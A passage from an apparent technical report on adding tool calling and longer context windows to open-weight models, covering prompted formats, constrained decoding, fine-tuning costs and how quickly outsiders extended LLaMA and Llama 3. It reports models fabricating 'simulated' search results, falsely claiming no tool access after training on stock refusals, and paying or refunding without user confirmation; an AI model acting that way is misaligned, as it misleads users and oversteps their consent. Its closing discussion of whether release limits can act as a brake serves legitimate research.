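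A different description of the tools removed most of this weakness. It raised the rate of tool calls to 97 per cent for Qwen3-8B, 100 for Llama 3.1 8B and 94 for Phi-4, which had called a tool only half the time with the original description. Even the original plain-text loop raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy to 92 per cent, from 52 when the model reasoned without tools.

### A yes or no for every tool

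JSON may be a poor tool-call format for a model that has learned mostly from ordinary prose. *Natural Language Tools* (Johnson, Pain and West, 2025) replaces it with a checklist. In a separate step, the model thinks about the user's message, then writes the name of every tool followed by YES or NO. A simple parser runs the tools marked YES, and another step produces the reply.

Johnson and colleagues compared the checklist with native calling in ten models. They tested two scenarios, customer service for a music venue, with seven tools, and mental health support, with eight. An answer counted as correct only if the model chose exactly the right set of tools. Average accuracy rose from 69.1 per cent with native calls to 87.5 per cent with the checklist. Open-weight models gained most, rising from 58.7 to 84.8 per cent.

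The checklist also worked for DeepSeek R1, which had no native tool calling. R1 scored 94.1 per cent, about the same as Claude Sonnet 4 with the checklist. R1 is much stronger than DeepSeek-MoE or Minerva, and its result shows that a capable model can choose tools well without tool-call tokens.

The 18-point average gain probably overstates the advantage of natural language. The 6,400 trials used only 32 different user messages, and the checklist changed several things at once. With it, the model chose tools in a separate step, was told to think first and had to consider every tool by name. Some native scores were also suspiciously low. Kimi K2 scored 40 per cent with native calls and 90 with the checklist, but on MCPVerse it scored 59.4 with native calls and 60.6 with prompted ones.

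Agents also need more than this experiment tested. None of the tools took arguments, so the model could call a weather tool but couldn't specify a location. Each trial was a single message with no history. Listing every tool would become tedious with hundreds of them, although the checklist used 31 per cent fewer tokens than native calling with the seven or eight tools tested.

### Code as the tool format

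A model that can program already knows a precise format for calling functions. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) compared JSON calls with short Python scripts in 14 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, on 309 tasks from BFCL. Code matched or beat JSON in 11 of the 14 models, but its average accuracy was slightly lower, at 77.0 per cent against 78.6.

Three OpenAI models caused this, losing 20 to 27 points each. They wrote the characters `\n` instead of real line breaks, so any script longer than one line crashed. Without those three models, the averages are 82.3 per cent for code and 78.0 for JSON. A harness might repair many of the broken scripts automatically, so this looks more like a flaw in the interface than a limit on what the models can do.

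Code helps most when a task needs many calls. Claude Sonnet 5 made every required JSON call when a task needed up to 70 at once, but never made them all when it needed 100. With code, it still made all 100, because a loop takes the same few lines however many times it runs. A task with 48 calls took 5,097 tokens with JSON and 3,535 with code, so only the code version would fit in a 4,096-token window. With fewer than about 26 calls, code used more tokens than JSON because its instructions are longer.

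Patel and colleagues also cite an earlier project, CodeAct, in which using code raised the success rate on tasks with several tools by up to 20 per cent and cut the number of turns by 30 per cent.

Every model in the experiment sent its script through one native call to a tool named `execute`, and the functions only returned their own arguments, so these results don't directly show what a model without tool-call tokens can do. For a model that lacks native calls, the harness would look for a block of code in the reply instead, which is a small change that the experiment didn't test.

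### How constrained decoding guarantees the format

If a model keeps making mistakes in the chosen format, the harness can make those mistakes impossible. Suppose the weather function also takes a unit, which must be "celsius" or "fahrenheit". Constrained decoding works like this:

1. The developer writes a schema, a description of the allowed JSON. Here it requires a city, which can be any string, and one of the two units.
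2. Software turns the schema into a grammar, often in the form of a finite automaton. Each state of the automaton stands for a point in the output and determines what may follow.
3. Before each new token, the software checks the vocabulary against the current state and builds a mask, with 1 for every allowed token and 0 for every other.
4. The model computes its probabilities as usual. The software sets the blocked ones to zero, scales up the rest and picks a token.
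5. The automaton moves to its next state, and the process repeats until the output is complete.

If the model gives token *t* the probability *p*(*t*) and the mask value is *m*(*t*), the new probability is

$$p'(t) = \frac{m(t)\,p(t)}{\sum_u m(u)\,p(u)}$$

Suppose the model is about to write the unit and gives "C" an invented probability of 0.60, "celsius" 0.25, "metric" 0.10 and "fahrenheit" 0.05. The mask blocks "C" and "metric", which leaves a total of 0.30. Dividing by that total raises "celsius" to 0.25/0.30, or about 83 per cent, and "fahrenheit" to about 17 per cent.

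None of this requires training, because the mask acts on the model's output and leaves the weights unchanged. It does require access to the output probabilities, which anyone running an open-weight model has. Several free programs can apply the mask.

The mask doesn't slow the model down much. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) found that a JSON constraint made two 8-billion-parameter models 1.05 to 1.27 times slower in current serving software. In the worst case, Qwen3-8B fell from 1,155 tokens per second to 908.

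The choice of software can affect speed more than the constraint itself. In *JSONSchemaBench*, Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025) ran Llama 3.1 8B on function-call schemas with several programs that constrain its output. The model took 15.4 milliseconds per token with no constraint, about 30 with two of the programs and 6.4 with a third, Guidance. When the grammar allows only one continuation, such as the name of a required field, Guidance saves time by filling in the text without running the model.

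### What the mask can break

Forcing a format can make the content worse. Verma gave three models 200 maths problems and compared three kinds of answers: free-form, JSON requested in the prompt, and JSON enforced by a mask. The table shows the percentage correct.

| Model | Free text | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9 | 95.1 | 93.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8 | 79.5 | 75.1 |
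| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.9 | 80.5 | 55.2 |

Asking for JSON did little harm and sometimes helped, but enforcing it lowered Llama's score by 25 points. Geng and colleagues found that constrained decoding instead improved accuracy by up to 4 per cent, even on maths problems. The effect evidently depends on the model and the set-up, so a developer has to measure it. A harness can also let the model reason in free text and switch the mask on only for the tool call.

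A badly placed mask can disable tools completely. Li, Zhang and Lv (2026), in *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs*, noticed this in a business agent meant to search for information and then report it in JSON. All six open-weight models they tested called tools in every round without a schema for the report, and in none when the schema was on. Each model ran only five rounds per condition, but the cause is mechanical. The report has to start with an opening brace, so the mask blocks the marker that opens a native tool call.

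Some of the models produced misleading reports instead. One filled in a field stating that a search was necessary and then didn't search, while another described made-up findings as simulated search results. Neither telling the models that they had to use a tool nor fine-tuning them changed this, because the mask overrides the token probabilities the model computes.

The remedy is to let the model call tools with the mask off, then switch it on for the final report. Li and colleagues found that this restored tool use to 100 per cent and kept every report valid, but required one more model call. A grammar that allows either a tool call or a report should also work, because the conflict comes from a schema that describes only the report.

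A grammar that allows only tool names also forces the model to call a tool when none is suitable. Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, kept "None" in the grammar and found that small models (Qwen3, 0.6 to 4 billion parameters) still chose it less often than they should. Only half the questions had a suitable tool among the ten candidates.

For the smallest model in English, adding the grammar to one-line answers raised correct tool choices from 16.5 to 43.0 per cent but lowered correct refusals from 59.0 to 35.5 per cent. The largest fall in correct refusals for any model, compared with free generation, was 29.5 points. For the 4-billion-parameter model, correct refusals fell by about 9 points in English and did not fall in Korean.

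Lee also looked at how much probability the mask removed at the first token. The harm was unrelated to this amount below about 0.48 but rose steeply above that. In the weather example, the mask removes 0.70. A mask does little damage unless it blocks much of what the model was likely to write.

### Valid calls and good choices

Lacking a tool-call format doesn't by itself stop a model from acting as an agent. For a capable model with a few tools, a prompt and a parser often work about as well as native calls. If a model produces malformed JSON, masking invalid tokens during decoding can guarantee valid output. Neither method helps the model choose the right tool.

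Verma measured the share of calls that were valid and the share that were correct on simple BFCL requests. The first four numeric columns show both shares with and without a mask. The last column shows how often the model correctly made no call when none of the functions applied.

| Model | Valid | Valid, with mask | Correct | Correct, with mask | Rightly made no call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84.5% | 100% | 52.0% | 57.5% | 91.5% |
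| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 100% | 55.5% | 55.5% | 79.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 100% | 100% | 54.5% | 54.5% | 46.0% |

The mask made all of Qwen3-8B's invalid calls valid, but the number of correct calls rose by only about a third as much. Llama and Mistral already wrote valid JSON every time but were still wrong almost half the time. Mistral also made a call in more than half the cases where it should have made none.

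Invalid calls are the easier problem because the harness can detect them. If 84.5 per cent of calls are valid and an agent needs fifty in a row, it will almost never get through without an error. If the harness allows two retries for each call, and errors are independent, the chance rises to

$$\left(1 - 0.155^3\right)^{50} \approx 0.83$$

Masking invalid tokens during decoding guarantees that a tool call is validly formatted. But a parser can't detect a valid call to the wrong function, so the call runs normally and adds a misleading result to the agent's record.

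In Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's plain-text loop, whether tools helped depended on the task. All six models did better with tools when one call answered the question, as with the molecules. When the models had to look up figures in financial tables and combine them, all six did worse with tools than by reasoning alone, and Llama 3.1 8B's score fell from 55 to 22 per cent. When the researchers replaced the tools with ones that always returned "no information", four of the models often kept calling them until they ran out of attempts.

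## Fine-tuning experiments: teaching a model a tool format

Prompts and masks don't change the model's weights, so the harness has to supply the tool format on every call. Anyone with the weights can instead fine-tune the model to write calls in the right format on its own. For a small model, this takes between half an hour and half a day on one GPU. Training a model to finish long jobs takes far more GPU time, and the result depends heavily on what the model could do before training.

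### What changes in the model

A new special token needs a row in two tables, the embeddings at the input and a second table at the output. The output table also holds one list of numbers per token, and the model compares these lists with its final internal vector to score how likely each token is to come next. In Llama 3.1 8B each list has 4,096 numbers and the two tables are separate. One token to open a tool call and another to close it therefore add

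$$2 \text{ tokens} \times 2 \text{ tables} \times 4{,}096 = 16{,}384 \text{ values}$$

or about 0.0002 per cent of the model's 8 billion. The new rows mean nothing at first, and training has to give them useful values. Ordinary LoRA freezes both tables, so the developer must also set these rows to be trainable.

A developer can avoid all this by writing the tag with existing tokens, for example as the words "tool call" in angle brackets. The harness then searches the text for those characters. Each call becomes a few tokens longer, but the model's vocabulary stays the same.

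Either way, most of the learning happens in other weights, which determine when the model opens a call, which tool it names and what arguments it passes. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) used LoRA to adjust 26 million values in a 4-billion-parameter model, about 1,600 times as many as the two new tokens would add to Llama.

### What a tool-calling dataset contains

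Each training example pairs a situation with the right response. The situation consists of the tool descriptions, the user's request and any earlier turns. The response is usually one or more calls, but it can also be a question or a refusal. If *R* is the set of positions that the assistant wrote, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t \in R} \ln p(y_t \mid \text{everything before } t)$$

The model takes the user's messages and the tools' results as input but is not trained to generate them. This matters because an agent should wait for a tool's result rather than invent one.

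Toolformer, a 2023 project, had a model make its own training examples. According to Kovalenko and Redchych, the model inserted tool calls into ordinary text and kept those that made the next words easier to predict. In a sentence about 17 boxes of 23 apples, it would probably keep a calculator call just before the total of 391, but not one before the word "apples".

Later projects had strong models write whole dialogues. ToolACE invents both the tools and the requests, and includes requests that need several calls in order and requests that need none. APIGen, which supplied data for the xLAM family of tool-calling models, starts from the documentation of working tools and mostly covers single calls and calls that can run in parallel. Both projects check the format, execution and meaning of their examples and discard those that fail. *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for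 Function-Calling Agents* (Greenstein, Karnin and colleagues, 2026) puts the public releases at about 20,000 examples for ToolACE and 60,000 for APIGen.

*GENESISFUNC* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent pipeline. It starts with 1,000 existing tools and selects a few for each dialogue, along with some decoys. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro plays both the user and the assistant and writes four candidates per round, and a judge picks the best. The pipeline also keeps a record of past dialogues so that new ones cover different situations.

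A rule-based program then checked that every call named a real tool and filled in the required arguments, and GPT-4o checked the meaning. People reviewed the roughly 5 per cent of dialogues that failed a check or scored low, which took about 15 hours. The finished set has 2,000 single-turn dialogues, 2,000 multi-turn ones and 500 special cases, such as requests that no available tool can serve.

### How BFCL scores a call

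The 1,000 tools come from *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, the same benchmark that showed the gap between native and prompted calls in long conversations. For single-turn requests, BFCL splits the model's call into a function name and arguments and compares them with a reference answer, without needing to run the function. For a request about the weather in Oslo, a call is marked wrong if it names the wrong function or gives Bergen as the city, but not if it only contains extra spaces.

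The benchmark combines curated requests, written for it, with requests contributed by users. Some requests need one call and others several, and the model may have to choose among several functions. In the irrelevance test, none of the functions fits, so the model should make no call. The multi-turn test runs calls in simulated systems that keep track of changes, and some of its conversations leave out a function or a detail the model needs.

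Version 4 added web search and memory tasks. According to *bfcl v4*, a page in the manual of the EvalScope testing toolkit, these agentic tasks make up 40 per cent of the overall score and multi-turn conversations 30 per cent. Single-turn tests of curated requests, users' requests and irrelevance count for 10 per cent each, so a model with perfect results on these and zero on everything else would score only 30 out of 100.

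### Half an hour on one GPU

Xu and colleagues used rank-16 LoRA to fine-tune Qwen3-8B on their dialogues for three epochs. API-Bank and ACEBench are two other tool-calling tests. The scores are percentages.

| Test | Before | After supervised training |
|---|---|---|
| BFCL, curated requests | 88.6 | 93.3 |
| BFCL, users' requests | 77.8 | 83.8 |
| API-Bank | 55.6 | 64.8 |
| ACEBench, overall | 70.8 | 78.6 |
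| ACEBench, multi-turn only | 51.0 | 65.0 |

The training took about 30 minutes on one A800, which costs $1 at the rental price assumed earlier. Another experiment used supervised training for the single-turn and special cases and reinforcement learning for the multi-turn dialogues. This raised the multi-turn ACEBench score to 70.0. The reinforcement learning took about four hours on four A800s, which costs $32.

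Generating the data probably cost more than either kind of training. Xu and colleagues give no price, but they identify calls to commercial models as the main computing cost. Assuming each finished dialogue required 10 to 50 cents' worth of calls, the 4,500 dialogues cost $450 to $2,250, plus the 15 hours of review. A developer could avoid much of this expense by using the open-weight Qwen3-32B instead of Gemini, which lowered the trained model's BFCL results by less than 1 per cent. The dataset is also public, so other developers can use it for free.

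The BFCL gains somewhat overstate the improvement because the training used BFCL's own tool descriptions, though none of its test questions. API-Bank and ACEBench are better evidence that the skill carries over to new tools. Qwen3-8B could already call tools natively before this training, so the table shows how much training improves an existing skill, not what it takes to create one.

### Which data helps

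Greenstein and colleagues compared datasets by training Llama 3.1 8B on equally large samples of about 1,800 examples. Their own dataset aims for variety in how users phrase requests and in the values of the arguments. ToolACE's examples with a currency argument, for instance, mostly use US dollars. To avoid this, the method generates several candidates and favours those that add most to the diversity of the collection. If *D*(*E*) measures the diversity of the existing examples *E*, a candidate *c* scores

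$$D(E \cup \{c\}) - D(E)$$

The untrained model scored 38.3 per cent on BFCL's curated requests, including the irrelevance test. Training on APIGen's data raised its score to 77.1 per cent, compared with 77.8 per cent for ToolACE's data and 85.2 per cent for the more varied set.

Much of this improvement probably came from learning to answer in the format the test required. The same untrained Llama model scored 84.0 on curated requests in Xu and colleagues' tests, which did not cover irrelevance. That omission explains only part of the difference, because in Greenstein and colleagues' test the untrained model also got just half of the simplest Python calls right. The advantage of the varied data over the other two sets is more informative, since all three trained models were scored on the same test.

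Skill at single calls carried over to other datasets better than skill at more complicated patterns. The model trained on ToolACE got 89.1 per cent of APIGen's single-call requests right and 65.9 per cent of those in the varied set, but only 14.2 per cent of the varied set's requests for parallel calls. APIGen has no examples in which one call depends on the result of another, and the model trained on it got 27.0 per cent of such requests right. The ability to recognise when no tool was needed also transferred poorly. The models trained on the other two sets responded correctly to less than a third of APIGen's requests of this kind.

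### Format and ability in a small model

Phi-4-mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters, shows how much of a low score can be due to format. Kovalenko and Redchych found that BFCL's official parser could not detect a call in any of the model's answers. Most were prose, typically with the call written as Python code. The model therefore scored zero on curated requests and a perfect 100 on irrelevance. With a more lenient parser, it scored 24.7 on curated requests.

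They then trained it on about 21,000 examples, a mixture of public data and tasks in a simulated office with a calendar, email and contacts. Training took about 10 hours on one A100, cost $20, and raised the score to 74.5 with the official parser. Learning the format accounts for a third of the gain. The rest came from the model learning to make calls instead of explaining them, and to make several when a request needed them. Its accuracy on parallel calls rose from 12.0 per cent, measured with the lenient parser, to 78.0 per cent.

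Even that may have mostly brought out an existing ability. *Small Reasoning Models are Instruction Followers in Function Calling* reports that Phi-4-mini, with no further training, scored 77.4 per cent on a similar set of curated requests when the tools were described in ordinary instructions, compared with 9.5 per cent using native calling.

Fine-tuning has also helped other small models. In *Enhancing Tool Calling in LLMs with the International Tool Calling Dataset* (2026), fine-tuning brought 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models to about the level of the 7-billion versions and also improved results on outside benchmarks.

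Fine-tuning on the wrong data can undo a skill the model already has. Kovalenko and Redchych's first data mixture cut Qwen3-4B's score on curated requests from 88.0 to 31.4. The model made no tool call on 374 of 400 simple Python questions, and 255 of those 374 responses included a false statement that it had no access to the tool. The cause was several hundred public examples containing stock refusals. The model still completed 99.4 per cent of test tasks like those in its training data, so a developer who tested only on such tasks would have missed the problem.

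Removing the refusals restored the score to 84.8, but the model then called unsuitable tools more often, and its irrelevance score fell from 88.8 to 75.0. Adding 1,500 examples in which the tools looked relevant but couldn't do the job raised that score to 89.6. But these examples also made the model more likely to pay, cancel or refund without the user's confirmation in a simulated shop that it had not trained on. It did so 64 times over 547 tasks, compared with 24 before the extra examples and 7 before any training. The computing for this trial and error is cheap, at $20 a run, but finding the faults also takes human work.

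### Single calls and whole conversations

Kovalenko and Redchych ran the corrected recipe on four models. The table compares their scores on BFCL's curated single-turn requests and its multi-turn conversations.

| Model | Single-turn, before | After | Multi-turn, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 88.0 | 84.8 | 21.9 | 26.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 84.2 | 80.4 | 13.5 | 11.5 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.0 | 74.5 | 0.0 | 7.4 |
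| Falcon3-3B | 53.2 | 79.7 | 1.0 | 5.9 |

After training, all four models handled at least 74 per cent of single-turn requests, but none handled more than 27 per cent of the conversations. The two models that improved most on single-turn requests still failed more than 90 per cent of the conversations.

The training data included conversations with several turns, but the jobs were short. The best solution to an office task took about two calls on average. Three of the four models completed 99 per cent of such tasks after training, but that is weak evidence that they could complete a job with fifty calls. The models also did worse with unfamiliar tools in the simulated shop, where Qwen3-4B completed 82.6 per cent of tasks and the other three between 35 and 54 per cent.

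### From tool calls to long software tasks

In a long job, the model must choose dozens of tool calls that depend on one another and recover when some fail. Most published figures on training models to do this come from software repair.

*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning on Qwen3.5-9B. Each run made 10,240 attempts at software tasks and took between 168 and 401 GPU-hours. *Socratic-SWE* (2026) trained the same model in three rounds of about 15 hours on eight A100s. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained the larger Qwen3-14B, and each run occupied 64 A100s for six to eight days. This training is expensive partly because every attempt needs its own working copy of a program and its tests. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* had to keep up to 512 of these environments running at once.

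| Training | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls, 8B, supervised (Xu and colleagues) | 0.5 | $1 |
| Tool calls, up to 4B (Kovalenko and Redchych) | 10 | $20 |
| Software repair, 9B (Zhang and colleagues) | 168–401 | $336–$802 |
| Software repair, 9B (*Socratic-SWE*) | 360 | $720 |
| Software repair, 14B (*Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*) | 9,216–12,288 | $18,432–$24,576 |

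Even the software run that used the least computing used about 16 times as much as the tool-call training for small models. The estimate of 1,000 GPU-hours for context folding is in the same range as these projects. Experimentation adds to the computing required. To train and compare several agents with 7 to 14 billion parameters, *Function-Aware Fill-in-the-Middle as Mid-Training for Coding Agent Foundation Models* (2026) needed about 5,760 hours on H100s, which are faster and more expensive than A100s. Preliminary and discarded runs added about 30 per cent.

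The gains from fine-tuning vary widely. Training raised the score of Zhang and colleagues' model from 57.2 to 60.2 per cent on the SWE-Bench Verified tasks they used for testing, but made no difference on SWE-Bench Pro, another set of software tasks. They found that more than half of the original training tasks they checked had a test that rejected correct repairs. A model trained on a corrected collection reached 62.6 per cent on SWE-Bench Verified and gained 2.4 points on SWE-Bench Pro.

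Models that start out as poor agents can improve much more. *daVinci-Env* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes a comparison in which Qwen3-30B-A3B solved 22.0 per cent of SWE-Bench Verified before specialised training and 64.0 per cent after it. Training can also turn a plain text predictor into a competent software agent. Fu and colleagues built their own models from base versions of Qwen2.5, which had no instruction training. The 32-billion-parameter model reached 62.4 per cent and the 72-billion-parameter model 66.0 per cent.

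Fu and colleagues spent about $1.47 million preparing the training data. Building 45,320 software environments cost $891,000, and running another open-weight model, GLM-4.7, on the tasks and selecting the useful attempts cost $576,000. This produced about 13,000 successful runs for Qwen to imitate.

Someone who could reuse those runs would pay far less. Assuming the runs average 50,000 tokens, five passes through them total 3.25 billion tokens. Scaling up from YaRN's training as before gives about 2,300 GPU-hours for the 32-billion-parameter model, or $4,600. Fu and colleagues have published the environments, so others can avoid at least the largest part of the original expense.

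Teaching a small model to write valid tool calls costs tens of dollars, while teaching it to complete long software jobs costs hundreds to tens of thousands of dollars in computing, and possibly much more in data. A company could afford most of this, but a hobbyist might not be able to.

### What the base model has to bring

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model sometimes shows already. The method used by Zhang and colleagues has the model attempt each task eight times and compares each attempt's reward with the average for the group. If all eight fail, the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the task. When each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of a useful mixture of successes and failures is

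$$1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8$$

This is 99 per cent for a model that succeeds half the time, but only 7.7 per cent for one that succeeds once in a hundred attempts and 0.8 per cent for one that succeeds once in a thousand, so a weak model wastes nearly all of its expensive attempts.

Tool-call training can reward partial success. Xu and colleagues gave one point for a correctly formatted call and up to three more for its content, including one for naming the right tool. *Socratic-SWE* similarly gives half the reward for a complete software repair and the rest for partial progress and for not breaking other features.

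Imitating a stronger model's successful runs, as Fu and colleagues did, also gives a model successes to learn from when it has none of its own. But results still depend on the starting model. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) applied the same combination of imitation and reinforcement learning to two Qwen3 models. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 38.9 per cent on SWE-Bench Verified, and the 30-billion-parameter model scored 63.5 per cent.

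A model already has some of what an agent needs before any such training. Fu and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model to repair software. Its score on the MMLU knowledge test did not change, while its score on HumanEval, a test of short programming problems, rose from 61 to 91 per cent. The training seems to have improved how the model worked through problems without adding much factual knowledge.

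In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) found another kind of hidden ability. They trained a simple classifier on the internal vectors of six models to predict, before the model wrote anything, whether it would need a tool to answer correctly. Given one question that needed a tool and one that didn't, the classifier scored the first higher 89 to 96 per cent of the time. The models often failed to use this information. When Llama 3.1 8B was told to reason first about whether to use a tool, its accuracy fell from 79.5 to 31.2 per cent, because it described a tool call but never made a valid one. Format training might fix a failure like that cheaply. But the six models were fairly recent and could already use tools, so the internal vectors of a model with no tool training might not contain this information.

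Better training data can make up for some of a smaller model's lack of ability. When Fu and colleagues trained their two models on an older collection of software tasks, the 72-billion-parameter model beat the 32-billion one by 13.2 points. With their own, more carefully selected data, the gap shrank to 3.6 points, almost entirely because the smaller model improved.

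## Observation of released models, and how risk rules treat later changes

In the experiments above, researchers removed a limit to study the result. Developers have also released several popular open-weight models with a short context window or without tool calling, and other people soon modified them for their own use.

### LLaMA and Llama 2 in 2023

Meta released LLaMA in February 2023 with a window of 2,048 tokens. By the end of June, kaiokendev, a hobbyist who found positional interpolation independently of Meta, had extended it to 8,192 with SuperHOT, a LoRA add-on for adult fiction. The longer window required two edits to the software that ran the model, one raising the maximum position to 8,192 and the other multiplying every rotation frequency by 0.25.

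The training was tiny. In a model card on the sharing site Hugging Face, *SuperHOT Prototype 2 w/ 4-8K Context*, kaiokendev lists 1,200 training samples, of which about 400 were longer than LLaMA's original window. The LoRA had rank 2 and ran on a model stored in 4 bits. For the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, which has 40 layers and vectors of 5,120 numbers, rank-2 matrices on the four attention weights come to

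$$40 \times 4 \times 2 \times (5{,}120 + 5{,}120) \approx 3.3 \text{ million values}$$

or about 0.03 per cent of the model. The testing was just as informal. kaiokendev trained on 4,000-token sequences, found that the model held up to 6,000, and assumed it would reach 8,000. A version for 16,384 tokens, *SuperHOT Prototype 2 w/ 16K Context*, was online by 2 July.

The first careful tests came from researchers who were extending LLaMA to 16,384 tokens at the same time. LMSYS Org's *How Long Can Open-Source LLMs Truly Promise on Context Length?* (2023) puts the cost of their LongChat models at about $300 for the 7-billion-parameter model and $700 for the 13-billion-parameter model, at $3 per A100-hour. The larger model could reliably name the first topic of a long conversation but became less accurate at finding an exact number once the text passed 12,000 tokens.

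Other open models fell much further short of their stated windows. MPT-7B-storywriter, with a claimed window of 84,000 tokens, named the right topic barely half the time at 16,000 tokens. ChatGLM2-6B was right 46 per cent of the time at 6,000 tokens, within its claimed window of 8,000.

Llama 2 followed on 18 July with a context window of 4,096 tokens. Ten days later the cloud company Together AI released a version of the 7-billion-parameter model with a 32,000-token window, which it made by training the model on another 1.5 billion tokens with positional interpolation. Together AI's *Preparing for the era of 32K context* (2023) includes a test in which the model answers a question from a set of documents, only one of which contains the answer. When the text was too long for the original Llama 2, the test harness truncated it.

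| Version | 20 documents (2,900 tokens) | 100 documents (14,800 tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, text cut to fit | 24.5% | 19.3% |
| Extended to 32,000 tokens | 31.5% | 22.3% |
| Extended, then trained on this task | 46.6% | 37.2% |

The extended model already led the original by 7 points when the documents fitted both windows, probably because Together AI had included instructions and worked examples in the training. With 100 documents the lead shrank to 3 points, even though the extended model received all the text and the original received little more than a quarter of it. Someone judging the release only by its window would have expected a much larger lead. Training on the task then added 15 points.

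Nous Research, a group that publishes modified open-weight models, hosted the YaRN versions of Llama 2. Besides the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models described earlier, Peng and colleagues list a 70-billion-parameter version with a 32,000-token context window. They later released YaRN versions of Mistral 7B, another company's model, and published their code and data.

### Llama 3, a model with both limits

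The best natural test is Llama 3, which Meta released on 18 April 2024 with an 8,000-token window. Meta's later paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), marks these first versions as lacking long context and tool use.

Within about a week, by 25 April, the company Gradient had uploaded *Llama-3-8B-Instruct-262k*, which extended the window to 262,000 tokens. The company soon extended it past a million. According to Ollama's *llama3-gradient*, a download page for the million-token version, all stages of the training together used 1.4 billion tokens, less than 0.01 per cent of what Meta had used to train Llama 3. An individual developer, winglian, extended the window to 64,000 tokens in *Llama 3 8B 64K*, using PoSE and 300 million tokens of training on texts of only 6,000 to 8,000 tokens.

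A version of Llama 3 8B with tool calling appeared 12 days after the original model's release. Nous Research trained this version, *Hermes 2 Pro*, which Featherless' *Hermes 2 Pro Llama 3 8B* (2024) dates to 30 April, on a purpose-made dataset of function calls and JSON answers. It also made the opening and closing tags for tool lists, tool calls and tool results into single tokens. Nous Research reports scores of 90 per cent on its own function-calling test and 84 per cent on its test of JSON output. With 4-bit weights, the model needs about 5 GB of graphics memory, so many home computers could run it.

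In a second case, in July, the chip company Groq and its partner Glaive released tool-calling versions of Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They fully fine-tuned the smaller one and then trained it to prefer better answers over worse ones. By Groq's own measurements, which Willison reported in *Introducing Llama-3-Groq-Tool-Use Models*, the two models scored 89.06 and 90.76 on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the strongest commercial models at the time, scored 90.18.

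An 8-billion-parameter model was a worse agent than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the leaderboard did not yet test multi-turn conversations, on which small models later did badly. The scores are good evidence that outsiders could add the tool-calling format within weeks, and weak evidence of how well the model would do on long tasks.

Hermes 2 Pro also kept the 8,000-token window. Someone who wanted an agent with a long record and native tool calls would have had to combine two groups' work or let a harness summarise the record. Few people needed to do this for long, because Meta released Llama 3.1 in July with a 128,000-token window and tool support. Meta's *Llama 3.1* describes a format with a special token that the model outputs when it pauses for a tool call.

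### How developers extend their own models

Hobbyists and large developers lengthen context windows in much the same way. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens with a window of 4,000 tokens. It then applied YaRN and trained for 1,000 steps with a window of 32,000 tokens and another 1,000 with a window of 128,000. Both phases used a scale factor of 40 and the ramp limits recommended for Llama, *α* = 1 and *β* = 32.

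The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives a bill of 119,000 hours on H800 GPUs for the extension, out of 2.788 million for the whole training. That is 4.3 per cent, or $238,000 at $2 an hour. Long texts account for much of it. The first phase used 1,920 texts per step and the second 480 texts four times as long, so each processed

$$1{,}000 \times 1{,}920 \times 32{,}768 \approx 63 \text{ billion tokens}$$

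The two phases together used 126 billion tokens, 0.9 per cent as many as the main training. Each token took about five times as much GPU time as one in the main training. After instruction training, DeepSeek-V3 found sentences hidden in texts of all lengths up to 128,000 tokens, though that is the easiest kind of long-text test.

*Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (Mo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes context extension as a normal stage between a model's main training and its instruction training. The table compares DeepSeek-V3 with three other models in the survey.

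| Model | Main training (tokens) | Extension (tokens) | Share | Longest texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | 11 trillion | 75 billion | 0.7% | 8,000 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.8 trillion | 126 billion | 0.9% | 128,000 |
| Apple Foundation Model | 7.3 trillion | 100 billion | 1.4% | 32,000 |
| Llama 3 405B | 15 trillion | 800 billion | 5.3% | 128,000 |

Alibaba's Qwen3 models also fit the pattern. Alibaba first gave them ordinary training on 35 trillion tokens, then trained them on hundreds of billions more, using texts of up to 32,000 tokens. In 2026 JetBrains extended the context window of its coding model Mellum 2 from 8,192 to 131,072 tokens, again with YaRN.

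Developers spend far more on extending context windows than outsiders do. Fu, Kim and Peng (2024) found that training on 1 to 5 billion suitable tokens can be enough for a 128,000-token window. DeepSeek used at least 25 times as many. A company with millions of users has good reason to pay for more reliability than a hobbyist needs.

Developers now extend context windows before release, so few strong models still come out with a short one. The current open-weight models that UCSB lists have windows of 128,000 to 256,000 tokens, 62 to 125 times LLaMA's, and gpt-oss and the Qwen3 models support native tool calls. DeepSeek-MoE and Minerva, the models in the tool-calling experiments that had both a short window and no tool interface, are older and much weaker.

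### Why this history is weak evidence about a deliberate brake

Meta chose context windows of 2,048 and 8,000 tokens mostly to save computing, not to keep anyone from building agents, and it removed Llama 3's limits itself after three months. Nobody in these cases was trying to make extension difficult, so how quickly people extended these models gives only a rough idea of how hard it would be to extend a model designed to prevent it.

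The sample is also biased towards success. People seldom upload extensions that fail, and most of the scores above come from the models' developers. Outsiders who test such models often get worse results. On the RULER tasks, for example, Gradient's million-token Llama 3 70B had an effective context of only 16,000 tokens.

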